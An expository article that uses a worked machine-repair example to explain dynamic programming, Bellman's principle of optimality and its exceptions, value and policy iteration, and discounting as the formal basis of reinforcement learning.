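# Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control as the Formal Basis of Reinforcement Learning Agents

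## What problem does an agent that acts over time have to solve?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical signal, the reward, that scores how well it is doing. From about 1950, before the field existed, mathematicians and engineers worked out what it means to choose well when each choice changes the situation in which the next is made. They also worked out how to compute the best choices when the rules of the situation are known. Their general method is dynamic programming. Optimal control is the related engineering discipline of finding the best way to steer a physical system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant. Reinforcement learning's definition of an optimal agent comes from this work almost unchanged. An agent here is whatever makes the choices, whether a program or a factory manager, and the mathematics does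 not require it to have wishes or understanding.

An agent that acts over time has to account for the delayed effects of its actions. Each action brings an immediate reward, which is usually easy to look up, but it also changes the state of the world in a way that makes later rewards larger or smaller. An agent that compares only immediate rewards will get many of these problems wrong.

### A machine that wears out

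Richard Bellman, the American mathematician who founded dynamic programming, listed replacing factory machinery among its uses. A very small problem of this kind is enough to introduce all the basic terms.

A factory owner has one machine, which is either good or worn. The owner always runs a good machine. This earns 4 per step (a week, say), and with probability 1/2 the machine is worn by the start of the next step. The owner can either run or repair a worn machine. Running it earns 2 and leaves it worn. Repairing it takes the whole step and earns 0, but the machine is good again at the start of the next step.

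Repairing the machine earns nothing in the week it is done, so an owner who is closing the factory at the end of the week loses 2 by repairing. With two weeks left, repairing the machine and then running it for a week earns 0 + 4, the same as running the worn machine for both weeks. Any gain from repairing must therefore come after the second week.

The *state* is the information that, together with future actions, fixes the probabilities of everything that follows. In this example, "good" or "worn" is enough. If a machine wore out faster after five repairs than when new, the owner would have to include the number of past repairs in the state. A state description that leaves out nothing relevant is called *Markov*. Almost any process can be given such a description if the state includes enough information, but a larger state takes more computation.

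The state at step $t$ is $s_t$, and the *action* the agent takes there is $a_t$. The *transition probability* $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, so $p(\text{worn} \mid \text{good}, \text{run}) = 1/2$. The *reward function* $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$, so $r(\text{worn}, \text{repair}) = 0$. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which reward counts, and it may be infinite.

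Over an infinite horizon, an owner who never repairs and an owner who always does will both earn an infinite sum, so their totals can't be used to rank them. The problem is usually solved with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 4 is worth 3.6 after one step and 3.24 after two. The total is finite as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. One can read γ as an interest rate, or as the chance that the factory is still open next week. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, together with a discount factor or a horizon, make up a *Markov decision process*.

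The owner needs a *policy*, a rule π that gives the action to take in each state. A fixed schedule such as "run three weeks, then repair" would work poorly, since nobody knows in advance when the machine will wear out. Bellman, in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), made the policy the starting point of the subject. The classical approach was to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return from each and pick the sequence with the largest. He objected that this demands far too much information, since it is enough to know what to do now, given the current state. Where chance plays a part, he thought listing the sequences was "virtually impossible".

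The *value function* of a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from each state for an agent that follows it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0,\pi(s_0)) + \gamma\, r(s_1,\pi(s_1)) + \gamma^{2}\, r(s_2,\pi(s_2)) + \cdots \,\big], \quad \text{starting from } s_0 = s$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all possible random outcomes. If γ = 0.9 and the owner never repairs the machine, a worn machine earns a discounted total of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A good machine earns an extra 2 each week it stays good. It is good now, good next week with probability 1/2, good the week after with probability 1/4, and so on, so the discounted extra averages 2(1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …), or about 3.64. The value of a good machine to this owner is therefore about 23.64.

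A related quantity, the *action value*, is the value of taking action $a$ once and following π afterward.

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

Running the worn machine is worth 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, as before. Repairing it once, and never again, is worth 0 + 0.9 × 23.64, or about 21.27. The single repair is worth more, and all of its value comes from later steps. Philosophers would call the earnings a *terminal* goal, which the owner wants for itself, and the good machine an *instrumental* goal, which the owner wants because it leads to earnings.

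With γ = 0.5, the same sums give 3.33 for the repair and 4 for running on. Only the weight on the future has changed. An *optimal policy* is one whose value in every state is at least that of every other policy. As the example shows, calling a policy "optimal" means little without stating the reward, the horizon or discount factor, and the model of the world. Bellman likewise defined a policy as optimal according to "some preassigned criterion".

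### Maximising reward and minimising cost

Control engineers usually formulate the same problem by giving each step a cost and minimising the total. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for readers from both fields, relates the two formulations by setting $c(s,a) = -r(s,a)$. The expected total cost $J$ of a policy is then $-V$, so whichever policy maximises $V$ also minimises $J$. For the machine, the costs would be −4, −2 and 0.

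Those negative costs look odd to a control engineer, whose task is usually to bring a system to a target and hold it there, with costs that are zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The machine fits that pattern too if the owner measures each step's shortfall from the best possible earnings: 0 for running a good machine, 2 for running a worn one, and 4 for a repair. This adds 4 to the cost of every step, and so 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 to the total for every policy, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Changing rewards to costs by reversing the sign never changes which policy is best, but adding a constant can. In a maze where the run ends at the exit, a reward of −1 per step favours the quickest way out. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the best policy is then never to leave.

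*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) proves that the two models are equivalent for any objective that is linear in the sequence of step costs, including total, discounted and long-run average cost, and their expected values. The heading over the proof calls them "almost" equivalent, but this reservation is more about how researchers use rewards than about the mathematics. The idea of reward comes from animal conditioning, and the paper argues that it tempts researchers to invent rewards that "motivate" a robot to behave in ways they had already decided on. It favors concrete rewards such as profit, which is what the numbers in the machine problem represent.

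The two vocabularies still confuse readers who move between the fields. Several rows of the following table come from a glossary by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas in his survey *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control | In the machine problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Controller or decision maker | The owner |
| Action | Control | Run, repair |
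| Reward $r$ | Cost of a stage, with the sign changed | 4, 2 or 0 |
| Value function $V$ | Cost function $J$, with the sign changed | 23.64 (good) and 20 (worn), if the owner never repairs |
| Action value $Q$ | Q-factor of a state and control | 21.27 for one repair |
| Discount factor γ | Discount factor α | 0.9 |
| Learning | Solving the problem without a model | Finding out by trial that repair pays |

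The difference in the last row matters because an owner who knows the probability of wear can work out the best policy with pencil and paper, while one who doesn't has to run the machine and observe what happens.

### How the two traditions met

Bellman came to the subject almost by accident in the summer of 1949, when he was an associate professor at Stanford and a consultant for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Ed Paxson, a colleague at RAND, suggested that he look at "multistage decision processes". *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) collects the relevant passages of Bellman's autobiography, including a well-known story about the name. Bellman says he chose "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 to hide his mathematical work from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense with a "pathological fear and hatred"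 of the word "research". The story cannot be quite right as he tells it, because Wilson took office in January 1953 and Bellman had published a paper with "dynamic programming" in its title the year before.

The same memoir is more useful as an account of how slowly the ideas came together. Bellman had built the theory for decisions under chance, and he did not at first see that controlling a deterministic system was the same kind of problem. He changed his mind when he realized that the solution of a control problem is a policy, a rule for what to do in each state with a given amount of time left. Engineers already used the term "feedback" for acting on the current state. Bellman wrote of the years in which he missed the connection, "I should have, but I didn't". The technique he kept using to derive his equations became the principle of optimality.

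Bellman named Markov decision processes, and Ronald Howard, who was writing his doctoral thesis in 1957, did much to make them practical. His first application was deciding which customers should receive catalogues from the retailer Sears, Roebuck. Howard (2002) recalled a model with about 50 states, in which each step was a season and the reward was the profit from a customer's transition less the cost of the catalogues. The best policy differed from the one the company had been using. It did not have the highest immediate return, for the same reason that repairing a worn machine can be better than running it. The predicted gain was a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. Howard then spent about six months looking for a more direct way to find the best policy, and published the resulting method in 1960. His book used artificial examples because the Sears work was confidential.

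Research on trial-and-error learning developed separately, out of psychology. Its root is the *law of effect*, which Edward Thorndike stated in 1911: an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction, and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself, adjusting its score for a position to agree with the scores of later positions. This adjustment is very close to a basic operation of dynamic programming, yet Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports that he and his colleagues found no reference to Bellman in Samuel's publications, or to Samuel in Bellman's. Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton took up trial-and-error learning again in the late 1970s, and recognised the link to Bellman's work only after developing their own algorithms.

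In *Turing Award 2025*, a page of recollections, Christopher Watkins describes how one such link came about. At a workshop in California in 1987, Sutton handed him a paper in which a simple program learned to balance a pole. Watkins was convinced that some theory must explain why it worked, and he found that theory in a 1962 book by Bellman and Dreyfus. The book assumed that the reader knew the whole decision process. Watkins asked what an agent could do if it was inside the process and saw only one state at a time. In his 1989 thesis, he treated reinforcement learning as dynamic programming that the agent carries out bit by bit, from experience.

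The computing society ACM (2025) drew the same line between the two subjects when it gave Barto and Sutton the Turing Award, noting that the standard theory assumes the agent knows everything about the decision process, while in reinforcement learning both the environment and the rewards can be unknown. Barto now describes reinforcement learning as a collection of algorithms for approximating solutions to optimal control problems that involve chance. The two fields still differ in their priorities. Vernade and colleagues observe that control engineers, who work on physical plants, have historically put stability ahead of optimality, whereas reinforcement learning, which developed in simulators, is almost entirely about seeking the optimum.

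### Three meanings of "the agent's goal"

The phrase "the agent's goal" can refer to what the designer wants, to the reward function, or to whatever the trained system pursues. People who use this framework often speak as if it had a single meaning, but the three are easy to distinguish in the machine problem.

The owner wants a profitable business, but the rewards of 4, 2 and 0 may not capture that goal. Suppose a worn machine makes parts that customers return a month later, and the reward of 2 counts the sale but not the refund. A policy can then be optimal for the reward function and still lose the owner money, even if every calculation is correct. The solution is to correct the rewards, because a better algorithm would only find the same policy faster.

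Now suppose that the owner trains a program on these rewards instead of working out the policy by hand. The program's only input is a warning lamp, which throughout training lights up exactly when the machine is worn. Training produces the rule "repair when the lamp is on", which earns as much reward as any policy could. Then the bulb burns out, and the program keeps running a worn machine week after week. The reward function and the optimal policy have not changed, but the program's behaviour depended on the lamp. One could say that the program "pursued" a dark lamp, or that a rule this simple does not pursue anything. The reward function cannot settle which description is better, because it is a fact about the training set-up and not about the resulting program.

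Dynamic programming starts from a reward function and works out which behaviour would be optimal for it. It does not establish whether the reward function matches what the designer wanted, or whether a trained system comes to pursue its reward. Answering the second question partly requires empirical study of the system.

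## What does the principle of optimality say, and when does it hold?

With γ = 0.9, the owner of the worn machine does better to repair it once than never to repair it, but the owner wants the best of all possible policies. Bellman found a way to identify it by asking how an optimal policy must continue after its first step. His *principle of optimality* is that, whatever the initial state and initial decisions, an optimal policy's remaining decisions "must constitute an optimal policy" for the state those first decisions produced. For example, if the quickest road from Paris to Rome goes through Milan, then the section after Milan is the quickest road from Milan to Rome.

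### From the principle to an equation

Bellman started with a process of $N$ stages in which only the final state matters. A decision $k$ turns the state $p$ into a new state $T_k(p)$. Let $f_N(p)$ be the largest return available from $p$ with $N$ stages to go. After decision $k$ there are $N-1$ stages left, and by the principle the best that can follow is $f_{N-1}(T_k(p))$. It only remains to choose $k$:

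$$f_N(p) = \max_k f_{N-1}(T_k(p))$$

If chance affects the next state, the right-hand side becomes an average over the possible next states. If each step also earns a reward, that reward goes in too. Writing $V_n(s)$ for the value of the best policy with $n$ steps left, and setting $V_0 = 0$, the equation for the machine problem is

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big]$$

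This is the *Bellman equation* for a finite horizon. The proof replaces a worse continuation with a better one. Take a policy that is optimal from $s$ with $n$ steps left, and suppose its first action $a$ can lead to a state $s'$ from which the rest of the policy is worth only $W$, less than $V_{n-1}(s')$. Leave the policy alone everywhere else, but on reaching $s'$ switch to a continuation worth $V_{n-1}(s')$. The value of the whole policy goes up by

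$$\gamma\, p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[V_{n-1}(s') - W\big] > 0$$

so the original policy was not optimal after all. An optimal policy must therefore continue optimally from every state it can reach, and its value is the bracket in the Bellman equation for its first action. No other action can have a larger bracket, because the agent could have taken that action and continued optimally from there.

The proof requires $s'$ to have positive probability. It also assumes that the best continuation from $s'$ is the same however the agent got there, and that a better continuation always improves the whole. Each exception below comes from dropping one of these assumptions.

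### Working backwards through the machine problem

The equation gives $V_1$ from $V_0$, then $V_2$ from $V_1$, and so on, a procedure called *backward induction*. In the last week a good machine earns 4, and a worn one earns 2 if the owner runs it. With two weeks left, running the worn machine is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and repairing it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A good machine is equally likely to be good or worn next week, so it is worth 4 + 0.9 × (4 + 2)/2 = 6.7. With three weeks left, repairing the worn machine becomes the better choice, because it leads to a machine worth 6.7 instead of 4.

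| Weeks left | Good machine | Worn: run | Worn: repair | Best action if worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Run |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | Run |
| 3 | 8.725 | 5.42 | 6.03 | Repair |
| 4 | 10.64 | 7.43 | 7.85 | Repair |

Repair stays the best choice for any longer horizon, so the optimal policy is to repair a worn machine unless fewer than three weeks remain. For a 52-week year there are 2⁵² possible rules for the worn machine, about 4.5 quadrillion, since each week's entry can be "run" or "repair". Backward induction finds the best one with 52 comparisons. (When there is no last week, there is nowhere to start, and the owner needs another method.)

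Bellman's complaint that listing whole sequences of decisions demands too much information needs qualifying. If nothing is random and the starting state is known, a list of 52 decisions is shorter than a rule that covers every state. Dynamic programming still makes the search smaller, because it replaces one maximisation over as many unknowns as there are stages with a series of maximisations over single decisions. When outcomes are random, the list is no longer shorter, because it has to branch for every possible history, while the rule depends only on the current state and the time left.

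Sometimes the rule is also much simpler than the value function. One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one delicate mining machine. Anaconda holds an amount $x$ of gold. Each time the machine works there, it extracts a fraction $r$ of what is left with probability $p$, and otherwise breaks for good. For Bonanza the corresponding numbers are $y$, $s$ and $q$. The best policy is to dig in Anaconda whenever

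$$\frac{p\,r\,x}{1-p} > \frac{q\,s\,y}{1-q}$$

Each side is the expected gain divided by the risk of losing the machine. In the memoir that Dreyfus excerpted, Bellman recalled that he had never before seen a problem whose solution was easiest to state as a decision. He also warned that the ratio rule fails in more complicated problems, where Karlin and Shapiro had found a counterexample.

### When a better tail does not make a better whole

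Suppose a network engineer scores a route by the capacity of its lowest-capacity link. The first link has capacity 1, and from the second node there are two ways to finish the route, or two *tails*, with capacities 5 and 3. Both routes have capacity 1, so both are optimal, even though the tail with capacity 3 is not optimal from the second node. The equation still gives the right answer, since the smaller of 1 and 5 is 1, but backward induction finds only the route with the better tail.

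Furukawa and Iwamoto (1976), in *Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems*, worked out which property of the score each result needs. They considered scores determined by the first step and the score of the tail. If improving the tail never makes the whole worse, the equation holds, given a mild technical condition that is unnecessary when the maxima exist. If improving the tail always makes the whole strictly better, then every tail of an optimal policy is also optimal, which is how they read Bellman's principle. Sums of rewards have the stronger property, but products of non-negative numbers have only the weaker one, because a factor of zero makes everything after it irrelevant.

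The equation also fails if improving the tail can make the whole worse. *Routing on multiple optimality criteria* (2020), an article from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, gives an example in which routers choose the path with the highest capacity and break ties by choosing the shortest. Node v can reach x directly or through w, and it chooses the path through w because that path has a higher capacity. Node u reaches x through v, but the link from u to v is so narrow that both routes have the same capacity for u, which makes the shorter, direct path from v better. In the standard protocol each node extends the path its neighbour has chosen, so u's packets take the longer route through w.

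Chance causes a different problem for the weakest-link score. Suppose one tail always has a capacity of 4, and another has 10 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 5. The second tail is better on its own. But if the first link has a capacity of 3, the route with the certain tail has a capacity of 3, while the other route averages 1.5. A tail's average capacity is not enough to calculate the average for the whole route, so Furukawa and Iwamoto treat this score only for problems without chance.

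The problem is easier when the overall score always falls as the tail's score rises. If the tail's score is the denominator of a fraction, for example, making it smaller makes the fraction larger, so the best policy overall should continue with the worst possible tail. Iwamoto (1977), in *The Second Principle of Optimality*, applied this to nested fractions, where the correct equation alternates between maximising and minimising. He also pointed out that he had used the same name for both the recursive formula and the claim that every tail of an optimal policy is optimal. Much of the argument over Bellman's principle depends on which of the two is meant.

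### Putting the past into the state

Now suppose the owner wants total earnings as close as possible to 10, without discounting. The machine is worn and three weeks remain. If the owner has earned 4 so far, running the machine for three weeks brings the total to exactly 10. If the owner has earned only 2, running it brings the total to at most 8, whereas a repair leads to 10 with probability 1/2 and to 8 otherwise. The best action depends on past earnings, so "worn, with three weeks left" is no longer an adequate state.

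The equation holds again if the state includes the total so far. "Worn, three weeks left, 4 earned" and "worn, three weeks left, 2 earned" are then different states, each with its own best action. Adding the lowest capacity so far to the state likewise fixes the weakest-link example with chance.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, developed this idea for reinforcement learning, and call the added quantity the *stock*. To aim for a discounted total of 10, the agent starts with a stock of −10. After each step it adds the reward and divides by γ:

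$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

The division puts past rewards on the same scale as future ones. If $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onward, then $c_0 + G_0 = \gamma^t (c_t + G_t)$. An agent that brings $c_t + G_t$ close to zero therefore brings its original total close to 10. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could reach a range of specific scores, and the researchers used the stock to specify which one.

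If the state included the entire history, backward induction would work for the average of any score. But no two histories would share a state, and the method would amount to checking every history separately, so adding to the state is useful only if the addition is small.

Bellman's own model, in which only the final state counts, already has this form. The weakest-link problem can be written the same way if the state includes the lowest capacity so far. At the second node that capacity is 1, and it is still 1 at the end of either tail, so both tails are optimal for that state and the exception disappears. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich (1986), in *A new look at Bellman's principle of optimality*, argued that later writers had misconstrued the principle because they overlooked the special features of the model for which Bellman stated it. Sniedovich and Lew (2006), in *Dynamic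 Programming*, add that in this model the proof by contradiction is immediate. That seems right, since the return of the tail is the return of the whole. The practical difficulty remains, because someone still has to find a state that makes the model fit.

### States that the policy never reaches

Suppose an owner starts with a worn machine and three weeks to go. The optimal policy repairs it, so the machine is certain to be good with two weeks left, and the policy's entry for "worn, two weeks left" is never used. That entry could be "repair", which is worth 3.6 compared with 3.8 for running, or a much worse action, and the policy would still earn 6.03 from its starting state.

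Textbook-style statements of the principle often omit the condition that the optimal policy must reach the later state. *Engineering and Economic Analysis for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (2018) states that the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from a later state $x_i$, because otherwise we could switch to a better policy "once we reach" $x_i$. If the policy never reaches $x_i$, the switch improves nothing and the proof does not apply.

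Piunovskiy distinguishes a policy that is optimal from a given start from one that is *uniformly optimal*, meaning best after every possible history. Backward induction produces a uniformly optimal policy because it computes an action for every state and time, including those the policy never reaches. The difference matters when the model is wrong. For example, the machine model assumes that repairs never fail. If one does, the owner ends up in a state where a policy that is optimal only from the given start may choose badly.

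Porteus (1975), in *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality*, gave a subtler counterexample, in which an optimal policy takes a foolish action in a state that the process can reach, but only with probability zero. This can happen when states vary continuously, such as when a random number is exactly 0.5. Redefining optimality can make the principle hold, but the new definition is weaker. Porteus advised relying on the equations instead of the principle.

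The principle can also fail when the expected total reward is infinite. *When Bellman's Principle Fails* (Piunovskiy, 2009) gives an example in which a lottery with an infinite expected gain is followed by a choice between gaining 1 and gaining 2. The expected total is infinite either way, so a policy that takes the 1 is still optimal overall. Like the first link of capacity 1 in the network, the lottery keeps the later choice from affecting the overall value. This cannot happen when rewards are bounded and the horizon is finite, as in the machine problem.

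Whether unreached states are a counterexample to Bellman's principle depends on the definition of "optimal policy". His phrase "whatever the initial state and initial decisions are" includes bad first decisions, so it seems to describe a policy that is best from every state. Under that definition, the counterexample with the worn machine fails because its policy was never optimal. If a policy only has to be best from one starting state, the principle must be restricted to states that the policy reaches with positive probability. When his colleague Oliver Gross objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman replied, "Of course not. It's not even precise." He thought a good principle should guide the intuition. Sniedovich and Lew also consider the principle's validity a less useful question than how best to use it to explain the method. Mizutani and Dreyfus (2023), in *A tutorial on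 the art of dynamic programming*, put more weight on correctness. They argue that people should apply the principle "correctly and artfully" because reinforcement learning is built on it.

### The curse of dimensionality

The choice of state matters because backward induction needs a value for every state at every stage. A factory with 50 machines, each good or worn, has 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵. Bellman named this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality* in his 1957 book. If the machines do not affect one another, the owner can solve 50 small problems instead, but this doesn't work if they share one mechanic.

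The name "curse of dimensionality" is a little misleading because, as Sniedovich and Lew point out, the trouble comes from the number of states, and rewriting the variables does not help. One could encode the condition of all 50 machines as a single binary number, which has one dimension, but there would still be 2⁵⁰ values to calculate. If the machines are identical, however, it is enough to know how many are worn, and the problem has only 51 states.

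Two formulations with the same state variable can require different amounts of computation. Sniedovich and Lew consider filling a bag of capacity $W$ with the most valuable selection from $n$ kinds of item. Going through the kinds one by one and deciding how many of each to pack takes computation that grows with $W^2$, while adding one item at a time takes computation that grows only with $nW$.

Some problems remain hard under every known formulation. For a salesman who must visit $n$ cities by the shortest route, the state is the current city together with the set of cities already visited, which gives about $n2^n$ states. With 20 cities that is 21 million, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁷ possible tours. With 60 cities it is about 7 × 10¹⁹, too many to tabulate. No one knows a method that solves this problem quickly in every case, so the difficulty comes at least partly from the problem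 itself. Finding the shortest road between two cities, by contrast, requires only one value per junction, and dynamic programming solves it quickly even on large maps.

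## How is the best policy defined and found when there is no last step?

An owner who expects to run the factory indefinitely has no last week from which to work backwards, but the future looks the same from every week. The best value obtainable from a worn machine is therefore the same now as it will be next year, and the number of weeks left drops out of the Bellman equation. Writing $V^*(s)$ for the value of the best policy from state $s$, the equation becomes

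$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

For the machine with γ = 0.9, this is a pair of equations:

$$V^*(\text{good}) = 4 + 0.45\,[V^*(\text{good}) + V^*(\text{worn})]$$
$$V^*(\text{worn}) = \max\{\, 2 + 0.9\,V^*(\text{worn}),\;\; 0.9\,V^*(\text{good}) \,\}$$

The unknown values now appear on both sides of the Bellman equation. Such an equation can have no solution, like $x = x + 1$, or infinitely many, like $x = x$, but the Bellman equation has exactly one when γ is below 1.

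### Why there is exactly one solution

Take any estimate $V$ of the value function, however bad, and put it into the right-hand side. The result is a new estimate, $TV$:

$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

The mapping $T$ is the *Bellman operator*, and a solution of the Bellman equation is an estimate that $T$ leaves unchanged. Let the distance $\lVert V - W \rVert$ between two estimates be their largest difference in any state. Then

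$$\lVert TV - TW \rVert \le \gamma\, \lVert V - W \rVert$$

To prove this, let $d$ be the distance between $V$ and $W$. For any action in any state, the two brackets contain the same reward, so they differ only by $\gamma$ times an average of the differences between $V$ and $W$. Each difference is at most $d$, so the brackets differ by at most $\gamma d$. Let $a$ be the best action in state $s$ according to $V$. Its bracket under $W$ is at most $\gamma d$ lower, and the maximum under $W$ is at least as large as that bracket, so $(TW)(s)$ is at least $(TV)(s) - \gamma d$. Exchanging $V$ and $W$ gives the opposite inequality.

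Such a mapping is a *contraction*, and it can have only one solution. If two solutions were a distance $d$ apart, $T$ would bring them to within γ$d$ of each other, but $T$ leaves solutions unchanged, so $d$ must be zero. A solution also exists, because when we apply $T$ repeatedly, each change is at most γ times the one before, so the estimates converge to a limit that $T$ leaves unchanged.

This limit is the value of the best policy. Starting from zero, $n$ applications of $T$ give $V_n$, the most that any policy can earn in $n$ steps. Rewards after step $n$ change the total by at most $\gamma^n R/(1-\gamma)$, where $R$ is the size of the largest reward, and this bound goes to zero as $n$ grows. No policy can therefore earn more than the limit, even one that uses the whole history. A policy that always takes the maximising action achieves the limit, because its value satisfies the same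 equation. The owner therefore needs only a fixed rule that picks an action from the current state, regardless of the time step.

### Value iteration

Applying $T$ repeatedly is also a practical method, called *value iteration*. The table for the last four weeks contains its first four rounds, in which the value of a good machine rises from 4 to 10.64, still well below the true value of 27.59. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most 0.9, so the error after $n$ rounds is at most 27.59 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.01 after 76 rounds. With γ = 0.99, the same accuracy takes about 1,000 rounds.

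Someone running the method does not know the true values, but can bound the error from the size of the last change:

$$\lVert V_{n+1} - V^* \rVert \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \lVert V_{n+1} - V_n \rVert$$

In the fourth round the largest change is 1.91, so no value can be off by more than about 17.2. The actual error is 17.0.

An owner mostly cares about the policy, though, which can be right while the values are still far off. After two rounds the estimates are 6.7 for a good machine and 3.8 for a worn one, but repair already looks like the better action. The difference between the estimates, 2.9, is close to the true difference of 2.76, and adding the same amount to every state's value never changes which action looks best. In general, if every value is within ε of the truth, a policy that picks the best-looking action loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). That is 18ε when γ = 0.9 and 198ε when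 γ = 0.99, so the guarantee weakens as the distant future matters more.

### Policy iteration

The method that Howard published in 1960 is *policy iteration*. It starts from any policy and alternates two steps. The first computes the policy's value exactly. Once the policy is fixed there is no maximum left in the equation, only ordinary linear equations, whose solution Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, write in the equivalent of this form:

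$$V^{\pi} = (I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} r_{\pi}$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, $r_\pi$ is the list of its rewards, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In each state, the second step selects the action with the highest action value, assuming the agent follows the old policy afterward.

Suppose the owner starts by never repairing, which gives 23.64 for a good machine and 20 for a worn one. One repair is worth 21.27, so the second step switches the worn state to "repair". To evaluate the new policy, substitute $V(\text{worn}) = 0.9\,V(\text{good})$ into the equation for a good machine:

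$$V(\text{good}) = 4 + 0.855\,V(\text{good}) = \frac{4}{0.145} \approx 27.59$$

A worn machine is then worth 24.83. Running it once before going back to repairs would give 2 + 0.9 × 24.83 = 24.34, which is less, so the policy stays the same and the method stops after one improvement.

The comparison in the second step predicted a gain of only 1.27, from one repair followed by the old policy, but the actual gain was 4.83. The actual gain is never smaller than the predicted one. If using the new action once is at least as good as the old policy in every state, then using it twice is at least as good as using it once, because the second use replaces a continuation with one that is no worse. Repeating the argument shows that the new policy is at least as good in every state, and strictly better wherever the switch brought a gain. The method therefore never returns to an earlier policy. Since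 there are finitely many policies, it must stop, and it stops only when no action beats the current one in any state, which means that the policy's values satisfy the Bellman equation.

A round of policy iteration raises the values at least as much as a round of value iteration from the same starting point, so each round multiplies the gap to the optimum by at most γ. The gap usually shrinks much faster in practice, which fits the view of policy iteration as Newton's method for solving equations.

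### How much the future must count before repair pays

The first section found that repair pays at γ = 0.9 and not at γ = 0.5. The exact threshold is easy to find. A repair costs 2 in lost earnings now. It then brings an extra 2 in each week the machine stays good: next week for certain, the week after with probability 1/2, and so on. Repair pays if

$$2\gamma\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{2} + \frac{\gamma^2}{4} + \cdots\right) = \frac{2\gamma}{1 - \gamma/2} \ge 2$$

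which holds when γ is at least 2/3. Below that, even one repair makes the never-repairing owner worse off, so policy iteration would stop at once and never repairing is optimal. At exactly 2/3 the two policies tie.

| γ | Worn machine, never repairing | Worn machine, always repairing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 24.83 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 264.9 |

All four rows have the same reward function. If γ is the chance that the factory is still open next week, an owner who estimates a 40% risk of closure should leave the machine worn, and one who estimates a 30% risk should repair it.

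### Total, discounted and average reward

Maximising total reward without discounting avoids having to choose γ. This works when every sensible policy eventually reaches an end, as in finding the shortest route to a destination, but not for a machine that runs forever.

Average reward per step ranks the owner's policies. A good machine lasts two weeks on average and earns 8 in that time. The repair then takes a week, so always repairing earns 8/3, or about 2.67, per week. Never repairing earns 2 per week in the long run. In any finite problem, some policy is optimal under discounting for every γ sufficiently close to 1, and that policy also has the best average reward. The weakness of the average is that temporary gains and losses don't affect it. An owner who leaves the machine worn for ten years and only then starts repairing has the same long-run average as one who starts today. Discounting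 gives the two different values, but someone has to choose γ.

A badly chosen discount factor can make the best policy one that never reaches the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* gives an example in which a robot starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5, moving one place left or right at each step. A step from position $x$ costs $x + 1$, and a step left from 0 leaves the robot where it is. Without discounting, walking straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the costs stop. Stepping left from 0 forever costs 1 per step, so its total is infinite.

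With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the infinite series of 1s adds up to only 10, while the walk costs

$$1 + 1.8 + 2.43 + 2.92 + 3.28 \approx 11.43$$

so the optimal robot stays at the wall. It would do so for any discount factor below about 0.916. If it started at position 2, it would walk to the goal even at 0.9, because the remaining walk costs 10.65 and going back to the wall costs 12.9.

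The reason is that discounting caps the cost of never finishing. A loop that costs $c$ per step has a total discounted cost of at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, so it is preferred to any path to the goal with a higher discounted cost. The paper proves that wherever the goal is reachable but a loop is also possible, some choice of positive step costs and discount factor makes the discounted optimum miss the goal. For fixed costs in a finite problem, a discount factor close enough to 1 prevents this, but how close depends on the costs and the length of the path. The paper describes discounting as a dangerous departure from the real cost in robotics, but allows that it might suit financial markets. That distinction seems fair, because a firm that pays interest or might close cares about the discounted total, and never finishing an expensive project can be the right decision for it.

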